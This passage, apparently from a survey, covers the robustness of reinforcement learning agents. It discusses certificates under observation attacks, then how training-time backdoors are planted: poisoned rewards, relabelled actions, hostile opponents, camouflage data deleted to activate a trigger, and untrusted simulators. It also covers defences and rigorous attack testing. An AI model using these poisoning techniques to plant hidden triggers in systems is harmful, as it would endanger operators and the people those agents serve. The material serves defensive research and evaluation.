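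This certificate guarantees that the policy's action at one step stays the same. If that holds at every step, the return stays the same too. But as Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021) note in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, a single uncertified step can make the guarantee on the return useless or impractical to compute. The approach also doesn't suit continuous commands, because almost any change to the observation shifts them slightly.

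Two methods partly avoid this problem. CARRL uses the bounds to choose the action with the highest guaranteed Q-value, but the guarantee covers the network's estimate, not the reward the agent will receive. CROP can follow every action an attacker might cause and find the lowest resulting return. If the attacker can choose between two actions at each of 20 steps, the search could have about a million branches.

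### Certifying the return by adding noise

Kumar and colleagues certify the total reward directly, even if some actions change. Their method, policy smoothing, adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every observation before the policy sees it. The noise partly hides the attacker's changes. If the noisy policy reaches a given return with probability at least p when nobody attacks, then under attack it still does so with probability at least

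Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ )

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. B is the attacker's budget for the whole episode, measured as the square root of the sum of all squared changes. The attacker can divide this budget among the steps in any way and can base each change on everything that has happened so far.

Suppose a policy wins 95% of rounds with σ = 0.2. It is then guaranteed to win at least 74% of rounds under an attack of size B = 0.2, 36% at B = 0.4 and 9% at B = 0.6. The guarantee stays above 50% up to B = 0.33.

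That is a narrow range for images. In a round of Pong with 100 frames of 84 by 84 pixels, a budget of 0.33 lets the attacker change every pixel by a tenth of one brightness step, or every pixel of a single frame by one whole step. Erasing a pedestrian who covers 10 by 10 pixels, by changing each pixel by half the brightness scale, requires a budget of 5 for one frame. Long episodes make the problem worse, because an attacker with a fixed limit per frame has a total budget that grows with the square root of the number of frames. Kumar and colleagues certified single rounds of Pong and found that the certificates did not scale to full games.

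The researchers construct a case in which an attack achieves exactly the bound, so no better general formula is possible. The worst attacker in their proof uses the whole budget to change one number in the first observation. Real tasks may be less fragile. In the experiments, the smoothed policies withstood the attack much better than the certificates guaranteed, although the attack may have been weak. For Pong and pole balancing, the certified return was higher than the return an undefended agent earned under attack.

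The certificate requires 10,000 test episodes and holds with 95% confidence for the environment in which they took place. It applies only while the agent keeps adding the noise, which lowers its return when there is no attack. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which also covers attacks limited by the sum of their absolute changes, found in experiments that more noise made policies more robust, but too much noise reduced their reward.

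Developers usually prepare a policy for smoothing by training it with the same noise that smoothing adds. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (Wang, Moore and colleagues, 2025) adds a loss that widens the certified range at individual steps, because the range over the whole episode is hard to optimise directly. This loss can distort the Q-values, so a separate reference network learns them in the normal way and the main network is trained to match its choices. CAMP achieved up to twice the certified return of earlier training methods. It works with deep Q-learning, so it requires a fixed list of actions.

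### Certifying a cautious measure of return

An average return can hide rare disasters. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, certify a measure that gives bad outcomes more weight:

U = (1/β) × ln E[ exp(β × return) ], with β < 0

A policy that earns 10 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise has an average return of 9. With β = −0.4, its U is 5.4, so a policy that always earns 8 is preferable.

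The method finds the lowest U over all distributions of episodes within a set distance of the normal one, where that distance is large enough to cover every permitted attack. This is a convex problem with two unknowns, which the method solves using sampled episodes. The resulting lower bound for the smoothed policy holds with 99% confidence.

However, it assumes that the attacker alters only the first observation. The researchers argue that this change affects everything that follows, but their argument doesn't cover an attacker who waits for a critical moment. The formula of Kumar and colleagues avoids the assumption because it covers attacks at every step. It limits how far an attack can lower the probability of reaching each level of return, which also gives a lower bound on U. In the example, an attack of size σ/2 could reduce the probability of earning 10 from 0.9 to 0.78, and U from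 5.4 to 3.7.

The certified range again depends on the noise. Li, Panda and Xiang plot bounds for a lunar lander with σ = 0.05 and attack sizes up to 1. When the attack is limited by the sum of its absolute changes, their formula must allow for 68% of the probability moving to the worst outcomes at a size of 0.1, and 95% at 0.2. At larger sizes, the bound can hardly be better than the worst return the policy could produce.

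The paper also found that training with a negative β, which makes policies more cautious, generally raised the certified bounds, including those on the ordinary average return. In a machine maintenance task, cautious policies repaired the machine earlier, so a slightly false reading of its wear was less likely to change the decision. On the lunar lander, the bounds rose as β went from −0.3 to −0.7 but fell at −0.8, where the policy became too cautious.

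## Checking for backdoors planted during training

A policy can pass every test against small observation changes and still contain a backdoor. The attacker plants it during training by pairing a trigger, such as a patch in the corner of the screen, with a chosen action. The trigger can be visible, so it may change the observation by far more than the limit ε used in those tests. Testers who don't know what the trigger looks like are also unlikely to show it to the agent by chance.

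### How a trigger becomes attached to an action

Suppose the corridor robot also observes a warning lamp, which is normally off. Its table has separate entries for "cell 1, lamp off" and "cell 1, lamp on". During training, the attacker makes the lamp appear on in 1% of the robot's observations of cell 1. In those steps, the attacker also replaces the reward with 1 if the robot goes left and −1 if it goes right. With the lamp on, going left is worth about 1.4 and going right −0.44, so the robot learns to hit the wall. With the lamp off, it still goes right and earns 0.458, so an ordinary test reveals nothing wrong.

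The two sets of entries affect each other slightly. If the robot bumps into the wall with the lamp off, its next observation may show the lamp on, which now has a high value. This raises the entry for "left" with the lamp off from 0.312 to 0.321, still well below "right". If the attacker showed the lamp on 20% of the time, "left" would overtake "right" and the robot would wait at the wall for the lamp to come on. An attacker therefore has to alter very few steps or correct for this effect to keep the clean return high.

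Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019), in *TrojDRL*, used the same rewards of 1 and −1 to plant backdoors in agents for six Atari games. The trigger was a 3-by-3-pixel patch. They altered 20,000 of 80 million training states, or 0.025%, and the agents took the target action 99–100% of the time when the patch appeared. In Breakout with the patch showing, a backdoored agent lost a life after an average of 24 steps, compared with 723 for an ordinary agent. Without the patch, the backdoored agent lasted 660 steps and the ordinary one 613.

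In one version, the attacker could alter observations, actions and rewards, as a company hired to train the agent could. In another, the attacker altered only observations and rewards, as a malicious simulator could. The attack on Breakout worked almost as well in this second version.

### Rewards that account for the future

An attacker's fixed rewards fail if the target action forfeits enough future reward. *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Rathbun, Oprea and Amato, 2024) gives an example with two actions. The target action ends the episode with no reward, while the other leads to a reward of 1 at every later step, for a discounted total of 9 when γ = 0.9. If the attacker gives a reward of 1 for the target action and −1 for the other, their returns are 1 and −1 + 9 = 8, so the agent doesn't choose the target. The attacker's rewards would have to exceed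 4.5 in magnitude to change this, or 49.5 when γ = 0.99.

The earlier SleeperNets attack, which Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024), in *SleeperNets*, introduced, cancels the future instead. When the trigger is present, the victim receives

r = (1 for the target action, 0 for any other) − γV(s′)

where V(s′) is the value of the next state. The subtraction removes everything the agent would earn later, so the target action is always worth 1 and every other action 0. In the example, the other action gets a reward of −9, which exactly offsets its future return. The attacker also adjusts the reward just before each triggered observation, which removes the kind of leak seen in the corridor. With exact values, the best policy always takes the target action when triggered and is otherwise the same as without the attack.

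In practice, the attacker waits until an episode ends and estimates these values from the recorded rewards. It needs access to the agent's training machine to read the record and alter observations and rewards. In six environments, including driving, robot navigation and bitcoin trading, SleeperNets achieved 100% attack success and kept at least 96.5% of the clean return on average. The attacker could stop poisoning whenever the backdoor was already working, which reduced the share of altered steps to 0.001% in Breakout. However, each environment had only three training runs, and returns varied widely in some environments.

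The weakness of SleeperNets is the size of its rewards. In the Atari game Q\*bert, where genuine rewards lie between 0 and 1, it produced rewards from about −5 to 6. A simple range check detects these, and clipping them makes the attack much less effective.

Rathbun and colleagues' later attack, Q-Incept, stays within the range by changing the agent's recorded actions. The attacker trains its own Q-network to find steps where the agent chose a good action, then adds the trigger to the recorded observation and replaces the recorded action with the target action. The agent then learns from a record in which the target action led to a good outcome. In the two-action example, the target action now appears to be worth 1 + 9 = 10, against 9 for the other action. The attacker must be able to alter stored actions as well as observations and rewards.

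The table shows results when all three attacks had to keep rewards within the observed range. The last column gives the clean return after Q-Incept, followed by the clean return after SleeperNets.

| Environment | Altered steps | Q-Incept success | SleeperNets success | TrojDRL success | Clean return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q\*bert | 0.3% | 100% | 56% | 23% | 18,381 / 16,840 |
| Frogger | 0.3% | 100% | 0% | 4% | 392 / 367 |
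| Pacman | 0.3% | 100% | 11% | 14% | 583 / 666 |
| Breakout | 0.1% | 100% | 100% | 99% | 461 / 443 |
| Network defence (CAGE-2) | 1% | 93% | 0.1% | 6% | −45 / −50 |
| Motorway merging | 10% | 62% | 2% | 1% | 14.9 / 15.1 |
| Robot car | 0.1% | 100% | 87% | 54% | 12.0 / 9.2 |

In a separate test with a DQN victim on Q\*bert, altering 0.5% of steps gave 93% attack success and a clean return of 14,092, compared with 13,724 without poisoning. Motorway merging was the hardest case, partly because the agent learned faster than the attacker's Q-network. Training that Q-network in advance raised attack success to 93%. A range check is therefore worth having, but passing it doesn't show that the training data are clean.

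### Automatic tuning and hostile training partners

*UNIDOOR* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) adjusts the false reward automatically, so an attacker no longer has to find a suitable one by hand. It lets the agent learn its normal task first, then monitors clean performance and attack success as it adjusts the reward. It plants action-level backdoors, in which each trigger produces one action, such as a sharp turn. A policy-level backdoor instead switches the agent to a whole behaviour, such as driving to a different destination. The attacker needs to alter observations and stored experience, but doesn't need to know the learning algorithm. The researchers tested 53 backdoor designs on 11 tasks. When actions are continuous, they found the attacker also has to alter the recorded actions, because the agent rarely tries the target action by itself.

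*TooBadRL* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) optimises the trigger itself, choosing which sensor reading to change and by how much. It assumes an attacker who knows the environment well and can insert triggers and manipulate the learning signal during training. Attack success reached 99.9% on Acrobot and 98.3% on Hopper, while returns without the trigger stayed close to normal. These results depended heavily on when poisoning began. When the Hopper agent was poisoned from the start of training, its performance without the trigger stayed near zero, which any test would reveal.

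A training partner can plant a backdoor without altering the victim's data. *Fox in the Henhouse* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) considers a developer who downloads a ready-made opponent to train against. The opponent usually plays to win, but sometimes stands still for four steps as a trigger. If the victim responds with the attacker's chosen actions, the opponent starts losing on purpose. The victim's observations and rewards are genuine, and it earns more by responding to the trigger this way.

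With a trigger probability of 3%, a Boxing agent with a memory network responded to 91% of triggers. Its return was 82.6 against a normal opponent and 13.1 when triggers took up 30% of the steps. In Pong, agents responded to only 31–48% of triggers. The attack noticeably lowered one Pong agent's clean return, from 18.9 to 15.3. Reducing the trigger probability to 1% restored the clean return to 18.8 with almost the same attack success, so a normal score is poor evidence that an agent is safe.

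### Activating a backdoor by deleting data

Even a policy that behaves well when shown the trigger can become dangerous after its owner removes training data. *UBA-ORL* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this for offline learners. The attacker is an ordinary contributor who uploads two batches of trajectories, both with the trigger and equally high rewards. One batch pairs the trigger with harmful actions, while the other, the camouflage, pairs it with normal actions to counteract the first. The attacker later asks the provider to delete the camouflage, for instance under a privacy policy, and the harmful batch remains.

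The table shows how much return the policy lost when the trigger appeared for up to ten steps. TD3+BC, BCQ and IQL are offline learning algorithms. The last column shows the loss when the provider deleted the same number of clean trajectories instead of the camouflage.

| Robot and learner | Before deletion | Camouflage deleted | Clean data deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, TD3+BC | 173 | 934 | 244 |
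| Hopper, BCQ | 663 | 1,626 | 405 |
| Hopper, IQL | 936 | 1,110 | 787 |
| Walker2d, TD3+BC | 131 | 786 | 219 |
| Walker2d, BCQ | −106 | 877 | −303 |
| Walker2d, IQL | 218 | 464 | −154 |

Deleting the camouflage increased the loss of return caused by the trigger in every case, but the backdoor wasn't always well hidden to begin with. Before the deletion, the trigger reduced the IQL policy's return on Hopper by 26% and the BCQ policy's by 19%. For BCQ on Walker2d, the return with the trigger hardly changed (1,822 before the deletion, 1,777 after). The loss grew because the return without the trigger rose from 1,716 to 2,654.

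The attacker also has to supply a substantial share of the data. The two batches made up at most 10% of the trajectories in five cases and 15% in the sixth, and the researchers chose the proportions separately for each case. The attacker must be able to delete one batch while keeping the other, and to show the trigger after deployment. A provider could block this version by deleting all of a contributor's data whenever they withdraw any of it. The researchers didn't test a defence, but they suggest auditing the policy before and after each deletion.

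### Projecting observations onto clean data

If a trigger looks unlike anything in normal operation, a defender can remove it without finding it first. In *Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, Bharti, Zhang and colleagues (2022) collect observations from a clean environment and find the directions in which those observations normally vary. They then remove everything outside those directions from each new observation before passing it to the policy. For example, if the third of three sensors always reads zero in clean data, the method resets it to zero, which erases any trigger placed there. It would not remove a trigger made from unusual readings of the other two sensors.

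The defender needs a trustworthy environment and control over the policy's input, but doesn't have to retrain the policy. The number of clean interactions needed for the proof grows with 1/(1 − γ)⁴, which is 100 million when γ = 0.99. Much smaller samples may be enough in practice. *ORAN-DEFEND* (2026), which protects programs that control mobile networks, uses 2,048 clean states by default and reports full recovery with only eight. Both defences assume that the trigger lies outside the normal directions.

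Rathbun and colleagues tested the projection defence against an attacker who knows about it. On Q\*bert, the defence cut an ordinary trigger's success rate to 18% while keeping the return high, but the projection left a large mark from the trigger in the corner of the image. The defence-aware attacker ran the same projection during training and taught the agent to respond to that mark. Against this attack, no setting of the defence gave both low attack success and a high return.

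### Searching for triggers and unusual actions

A defender can also use Neural Cleanse, a method from image classification, to search for a small change to the input that makes the policy choose the same action in almost every state. It found a pattern close to the real patch in Kiourti and colleagues' targeted Breakout agent, but failed on an agent whose trigger caused random actions, since there was no single action to search for. Activation clustering looks for poisoned training examples that activate the network differently from clean ones, so it needs the training data. It failed because the poisoned examples didn't form a separate group, even when they made up 10% of the sample.

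*BIRD* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2023) searches for triggers in a trained reinforcement learning policy, using a clean environment, and then removes the backdoor. It doesn't need details of the attack or access to the training process. It does need the agent's value network, according to *PolicyGuard* (Guo and Huang, 2026). Rathbun and colleagues argue that an attacker could design a trigger to evade BIRD too, but their defence-aware experiment tested only the projection method.

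PolicyGuard looks for unusual behaviour instead of the trigger. It learns from clean runs which actions the agent normally takes in each state, and flags steps where the combination of state and action is unfamiliar. It needs a clean environment but not the policy's weights, and it can raise an alarm before the episode ends. It also covers triggers made up of an opponent's moves. On what Guo and Huang call hard-coded attacks, trigger searches scored about 0.5, no better than chance, while PolicyGuard scored about 0.87.

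Its average score across attacks was about 0.86, so a normal step looks more suspicious than a triggered one about 14% of the time. If triggers are rare, most alarms could be false. A backdoor would also be harder to notice if its target action is common in the current state. Guo and Huang include adaptive attacks in their evaluation, but a defender would still need to test attacks that use only familiar actions.

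### Pruning and retraining

Further training in a clean environment does little to remove a backdoor directly, because the trigger never appears. In the corridor, a robot that never sees the lamp on never updates the entries for it. A neural network shares weights between situations, so the backdoor may fade as a side effect. Liu and colleagues trained a backdoored agent against normal opponents for another 128,000 steps in the game Surround. The trigger's success rate fell only from 83.2% to 69.5%, and triggers still reduced the agent's return from 9.4 to 3.1. This defence requires access to the policy's weights and trustworthy opponents. The attack wasn't designed to survive further training, so the result doesn't show how well the defence would work against an attacker who planned for it.

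Pruning removes neurons that are rarely active on clean observations, in case the backdoor depends on them. It requires the agent's weights and a sample of clean observations, and it misses a backdoor that uses the same neurons as normal behaviour. There is little evidence that it works for reinforcement learning agents. Ma and colleagues tried two defences from conventional deep learning against UNIDOOR and found them ineffective. Li and colleagues report that their optimised triggers resist common detection and removal methods. Neither result shows how well pruning would work against an attacker who prepared for it.

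Training a new policy from scratch removes the old network's backdoor, but the new policy can learn the same backdoor from poisoned data. In the main UBA-ORL experiments, the provider deleted the camouflage and retrained from scratch, and the new policy learned the backdoor from the remaining data.

### Controlling simulators, partners and data

Both papers by Rathbun and colleagues recommend isolating the training system, which would stop an intruder from altering stored experience. A log of the agent's actual choices would expose the changes Q-Incept makes, provided the log comes from a part of the system the attacker can't reach. Isolation doesn't help if the developer installs a malicious simulator inside the protected system. UBA-ORL's literature review lists an attack, Daze, that works through the simulator without changing rewards, so checking the reward channel isn't enough either.

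Developers need to check training partners as carefully as simulators. The hostile opponent in *Fox in the Henhouse* has to track its own reward and switch between several behaviours, which takes more than an ordinary neural network. A developer who accepts only network weights and runs them in trusted code would block this version of the attack, although a later version might hide the switching inside the network. Training against opponents from several sources wasn't enough to prevent the attack, because Liu and colleagues could still plant the backdoor when the victim faced a varied group.

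For recorded data, the defender should know who contributed each trajectory and limit how much any one person can supply. *COPA*, by Wu, Li and colleagues, certifies offline policies against an attacker who can manipulate a subset of the training trajectories in any way. Limiting each person's contribution could make such certificates more useful. After deleting trajectories, the provider should treat the resulting policy as new and repeat its checks.

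None of these controls has been tested against an attack designed with knowledge of the defence, like the one that defeated projection. *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (2025) describes backdoors added after training, so the controls also depend on protecting the finished policy. A developer can reduce this risk by recording a cryptographic fingerprint of the approved weights and checking it before each deployment.

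## Testing a defence and reporting the result

A defended agent that keeps a high return in a test may be robust, or the attackers may have been weak. The return alone doesn't reveal which, so most of the work in a good test goes into the attackers. A tester can proceed in this order:

1. Write down the threat: which signal the attacker alters, what it sees and knows, what it wants, and its budget, in physical units if possible.
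2. Measure the clean return of the defended agent and of the best undefended agent available.
3. Run simple attacks, such as random changes, the largest permitted change in one direction, and a single gradient step.
4. Train strong attackers that plan ahead, such as SA-RL and PA-AD.
5. Tune those attackers against the agent with its defence switched on, and add attacks that worked on other agents.
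6. Repeat the test with new random seeds, including the training of the defended agent.
7. Report the lowest return and its uncertainty, together with the clean return and every attacker setting tried.

If the attack happens during training, as with reward poisoning and backdoors, each repetition in step 6 needs a complete poisoned training run.

Simple attacks take little effort and can be hard for more complex attacks to outperform. *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control* (2026) tests fake vehicle reports against a learned traffic-signal controller, using traffic recorded at a real intersection. Without an attack, the delay was about 5 seconds. A rule that always exaggerated the reports as much as possible, with no knowledge of the controller, raised it to about 17 seconds, as did a realistic attacker with full access to the controller's gradients.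 If a trained attacker can't match a rule like this, the tester should check the attacker before crediting the defence.

### Attackers tuned for one agent often fail on another

The largest study of attacker settings is the September 2026 evaluation by Andam and colleagues. They used 2,328 learned attackers per agent, while earlier work typically used 30 to 200. The attackers came from 776 combinations of settings, such as learning rates, with three random seeds for each. These settings affect how well an attacker learns, but not what it may change. The evaluation combined SA-RL and PA-AD with Robust SARSA, which trains a network to estimate the victim's Q-values and then searches for false observations that lead to low-valued actions.

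For each of six defences, the researchers listed the strongest 5% of the PA-AD settings, or about 22 of 432. They compared the lists using Jaccard similarity, the number of settings on both lists divided by the number on either. Two lists of 22 that share four settings have a similarity of 4/40, or 0.1. The similarity was low, so an attacker tuned on one agent can make another look more robust than it is.

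Changing the type of attack can also reverse the ranking of defences. The table shows the lowest return that each type of attack caused on the simulated Walker2d robot. Advis is the method that trains on returns under attack, which it estimates from ordinary episodes.

| Defence | Robust SARSA | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating training, PA-AD attacker | 1,624 | 4,701 | 3,737 |
| Advis | 3,190 | 2,155 | 3,620 |
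| SA-Reg | 803 | 401 | 591 |

A tester who used only SA-RL would have ranked alternating training far ahead of Advis. Robust SARSA reverses that order and cuts the return of alternating training by a further 65%.

An attack trained on a different agent can be stronger than one trained on the agent being tested. In *CCLab*, Chen, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) trained attackers against six congestion controllers, the programs that decide how fast a computer sends data over a network. Two of the controllers use machine learning. Four performed worst against an attacker trained on a different controller. TCP LP, a conventional design, used 75% of the available bandwidth against the attacker trained on it, but only 56% against one trained on the learned controller Canopy. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* reports that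 attacks built from recordings of undefended robots beat random changes in 40 of 54 tests on defended robots.

A thorough search takes a lot of computing time. Testing six defences took Andam and colleagues about 8,292 CPU-hours per simulated robot, or roughly 22 hours per defence on a 64-core machine. They also tried random samples of 7 to 56 Robust SARSA settings on one defence. None found a stronger attack than the full search, although the larger samples came close. A small random search can therefore be enough to reject a weak defence, but passing one isn't sufficient grounds for approval.

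The study's researchers chose each defence's final training settings by testing candidates against the full set of attackers, then reported results against the same set. This probably makes every defence look slightly stronger than it is. Testing against new attackers would have given a fairer figure.

### How an average hides a failure

Suppose a defence keeps a return of 3,000 against three attackers but only 900 against a fourth. The average is 2,475 and the median is 3,000. A second defence that keeps 2,300 against all four has a lower average and a lower median, but its worst return is more than twice as high. Adding weak attackers raises the first defence's average without changing its worst return. If it keeps 3,000 against 99 attackers and 900 against one, the average is 2,979.

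Averaging results over attacks can mislead because a real attacker can pick the method that works. Andam and colleagues compared five agents under 432 PA-AD attackers and found that the agent ranked first by both mean and median failed catastrophically against some of the attackers.

If occasional failures are tolerable, the lowest return can be too strict a measure. A tester can instead average the returns under the worst few per cent of attackers, a measure called conditional value at risk (CVaR). The tester should choose the percentage before seeing the results, because it can change which defence ranks higher. On Walker2d, for example, Advis did better than SA-Reg when the average covered the worst 2% of attackers or fewer, and SA-Reg did better beyond that.

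Averaging over episodes can hide failures too. Andam and colleagues summarise episode rewards against each attacker with the interquartile mean, which discards the lowest and highest quarters of the results. A policy that earns nothing in 20% of episodes and 3,000 in the rest would score 3,000. Reporting the share of failed episodes would reveal these failures.

The lowest return also needs a correction for luck. If 2,328 attackers were equally strong and each measurement had a standard error of 50, the lowest measured return would typically be about 170 below the true return. The tester should rerun the strongest few attackers on new episodes and report those results.

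Finally, the uncertainty has to include differences between training runs. Suppose a developer trains the same defence five times, and the resulting policies earn returns of 700, 800, 900, 1,000 and 1,100, each against its strongest attacker. The mean is 900, with a 95% confidence interval of about 700 to 1,100. Testing one of the policies for thousands more episodes wouldn't narrow this interval much, because most of the variation comes from training. Andam and colleagues trained each defence three times. On Walker2d, Advis leads alternating training by 531, but their returns have standard deviations of more than 1,200, so their ranking is uncertain.

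### What the RoAd-RL benchmark covers

A shared benchmark makes results easier to compare, but it tests only the attacks it contains. *RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026) presents a library for combining agents, attacks and defences. The researchers used it to test three learning algorithms (DQN, PPO and SAC) on a lunar lander and a motorway driving task. They tested each algorithm on each task under four attack conditions (three gradient attacks and no attack) and eight defence conditions (seven defences and no defence), for a total of 192 combinations. They ran 115,200 episodes with limits ε from 0 to 0.05.

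The benchmark's attacks all alter observations, not rewards or actions, and none of its attackers learn to plan ahead. Its defences all process observations before the policy sees them. Mohan and colleagues leave black-box attacks, adversarial training, certificates and groups of agents for future work. The seeds vary the test episodes, not the agents' training.

The most important omission is a test against attackers who know about the defence. The attacker uses the policy's gradient to compute a change to the observation, and the defence then processes the altered observation. A high score therefore shows only that the defence disrupts an attacker who didn't expect it.

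The benchmark's score is the area under the curve of return against ε, divided by the area if the return stayed at its clean value. This score is also an average, so it can hide a failure at some values of ε. An agent that keeps its full return up to ε = 0.025 and earns nothing at 0.05 would score 0.75.

Even so, the results show why a tester has to measure what a defence does to normal performance. These are scores under PGD, a gradient attack that takes several small steps:

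| Agent | No defence | Temporal smoothing | Attack detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lander, DQN | 0.85 | 0.87 | −2.02 |
| Lander, SAC | 0.59 | 0.75 | −0.63 |
| Driving, DQN | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Driving, SAC | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.17 |

Temporal smoothing averages the last three observations, and the detector replaces suspicious observations with earlier ones. The attack did not lower the SAC driver's score, but smoothing cut it by almost half. According to the paper's abstract, smoothing "consistently achieves strong performance", which is not true of this agent.

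### Why a weak defence can pass

Some agents look robust because they perform poorly even without an attack. The undefended PPO lander in RoAd-RL scored up to 1.47 under attack, which Mohan and colleagues attribute to a poor policy that sometimes benefits from noise. The PPO driver scored exactly 1.00 under every attack and every defence, as would a policy that always took the same action. A tester should check whether the attack changes any actions.

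Another cause is a gradient that gives the attacker no direction. Suppose an attack starts at the true observation and searches for the one that changes the policy's output most. The change is zero at the start, which is its minimum, so the gradient is also zero and the search needs a random push to begin. Andam and colleagues found that the original SA-Reg code made this push far too small when the steps were small, and that later projects built on the code inherited the mistake. The mistake weakened the training of a defence, but in an attack it would make the defence being tested look stronger.

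A defence can also remove the gradient, for example by rounding observations, which makes it zero almost everywhere. A slightly larger change to the observation may still alter the action. A tester can ignore the rounding when computing the gradient, or use an attacker such as SA-RL that doesn't need it.

Comparing attacks can expose these faults. A larger ε should never help the agent, and an attack with several gradient steps should usually do at least as much damage as one with a single step. On the DQN lander, RoAd-RL's single-step attack lowered the score to 0.79, while PGD lowered it only to 0.85. PGD therefore didn't find the worst change, but this doesn't prove an error, because both attacks maximise a loss rather than the damage to the return.

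Attackers can also be undertrained or have the wrong goal. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, pushed a simulated four-legged robot with forces of up to 100 newtons along each axis. Standard tests with random pushes caused no falls in 1,000 trials, but a learned attacker made the robot fall every time. The researchers also gave 100 volunteers with robotics backgrounds five minutes each to topple the robot with a joystick, and three succeeded.

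In another test, an attacker trained on the negative of the robot's reward made it walk badly but failed to topple it, because the reward mostly measures how well the robot walks. An attacker rewarded for ending the run did make it fall. Against a more robust controller, attackers that could alter only the walking commands, only the orientation readings or only the forces on the robot all failed. Altering any two of these together was enough, so testing each signal separately would have missed the weakness.

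A return measured under attack means little unless the limit on the attacker's changes, ε, is reported with it. Under the Robust SARSA attack, the Advis policy for Walker2d kept a return of 3,190 at ε = 0.05 but only 910 at ε = 0.1. The same ε can also set different kinds of limit. RoAd-RL limits the change to each reading for agents with discrete actions, but limits the Euclidean length of the whole change for agents with continuous ones. On the driving task, which has 25 readings, an attacker who changes all of the continuous SAC agent's readings equally can change each by only ε/5. This may partly explain why the agent looked so robust.

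Andam and colleagues' library, advrl, helps with some of these problems. It collects six robust training methods and the main observation attacks, and saves the seeds, settings and return of every test episode. It also saves the values used to rescale the sensor readings, which another tester would need to convert ε into physical units.

### Tests on physical robots

Most results so far come from simulation, including those for the guard that corrects drone commands. The best evidence that simulation can predict a physical failure comes from Shi and colleagues. They attacked ANYmal, a four-legged robot, running a controller that had helped a team win a DARPA contest in underground environments. The attacker had access to all the controller's inputs, sent walking commands of up to 0.5 metres per second, and altered the robot's estimate of its orientation.

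The robot lost its balance in both simulation and reality with orientation errors of up to 3 degrees, but stayed upright in both with errors of up to 2 degrees. When the real robot fell, the researchers stopped it before it hit the ground. Its ordinary estimation errors reached almost 3 degrees on a flat indoor floor, so the attack's errors were not much larger than normal. The researchers left pushes out of the physical test because they couldn't reproduce them accurately.

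The researchers then retrained the controller in simulation, with a 5% chance of facing the attacker instead of random disturbances. New attackers couldn't topple the robot with errors of up to 5 degrees, either in simulation or in the real world, and the controller followed commands about as accurately as before. Using new attackers is a much better test of the defence than running the old one again.

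Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, transferred a backdoor from simulation to hardware. The attacker supplies the simulator but can't see or change the rewards. When the trigger appears and the agent doesn't take the target action, the simulator replaces the agent's next few actions with random ones. If the agent does take it, the simulator continues as if the trigger had never appeared, so the agent learns that obeying the trigger is safer.

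In simulation, the attack succeeded 92% of the time at a road crossing and 93% of the time in a task where a robot carries a ball on a plate. The researchers then hung a plus-shaped piece of foam in front of the real robots' depth cameras. At the crossing, one robot drove into another, and in the other task the robot carrying the ball spun round and dropped it. The physical evidence is a few recorded runs, so the success rates apply only to simulation. The researchers had made the real rooms nearly identical to the simulated ones, which made it easier for the attack to transfer.

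Evidence is mixed on whether attacks through cameras carry over from simulation to real robots. In *Beyond the Patch* (2026), objects designed in simulation misled a real robot arm with only a slight loss of effect. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) reports that a printed patch made a robot fail every physical trial, but also that attacks generally transfer less well between simulated and physical settings. Real scenes contain more clutter and motion blur, and a robot's motion smoothing can partly compensate for bad decisions. Both studies concern robots that act on images, whether or not they were trained by reinforcement learning, so they provide only indirect evidence about reinforcement learning agents.

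The evidence is weaker for cars. Demontis and colleagues surveyed 86 studies of reinforcement learning security and found that attacks on driving agents had mostly been tested only in simulators, probably because of the cost of using actual cars. Researchers also rarely examined whether an attacker could compute the changes quickly enough on a moving vehicle.

### Tests on networks

*CCLab* sends real packets over emulated links, which brings it closer to real use than a pure simulation. Chen and colleagues first altered each controller's measurement of the shortest round-trip time by up to 50%. They acknowledge that this is unrealistic, because an attacker would need to break into the measuring software. They then varied the available bandwidth, which can also change without an attacker. Under the worst conditions found, the share of bandwidth used was 12 and 7 percentage points lower than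 under random variation for the two learned controllers, and 17 to 30 points lower for the four conventional ones. Learned controllers are therefore not always more fragile than conventional ones.

*Implementing and Evaluating Security in O-RAN* (2023) describes a black-box attack on an agent that divides a mobile network's capacity between types of traffic. An autoencoder reduced the attack's effect on scheduling decisions by a factor of about 2 and its effect on the division of capacity by a factor of more than 13. These figures measure how far the agent's actions moved from the intended ones, so they don't show how much service the network's users would have lost.

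### Attacks on deployed learners

In all these physical and network tests, researchers attacked systems they had set up themselves. The clearest documented attack on a deployed system that learned from the public is still the 2016 attack on Microsoft's chatbot Tay. It shows that hostile users will try to manipulate such a system and can succeed within hours. But the users didn't alter a numerical reward, so we can't use the attack to estimate how many false rewards an attacker would need to redirect a reinforcement learner.

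Demontis and colleagues describe current attacks on reinforcement learning as proofs of concept whose effect on real autonomous vehicles is uncertain. A lack of publicly reported attacks would be weak evidence of safety, because companies don't have to publish every incident and an attack that steers an agent without lowering its return could be mistaken for an ordinary change in behaviour.
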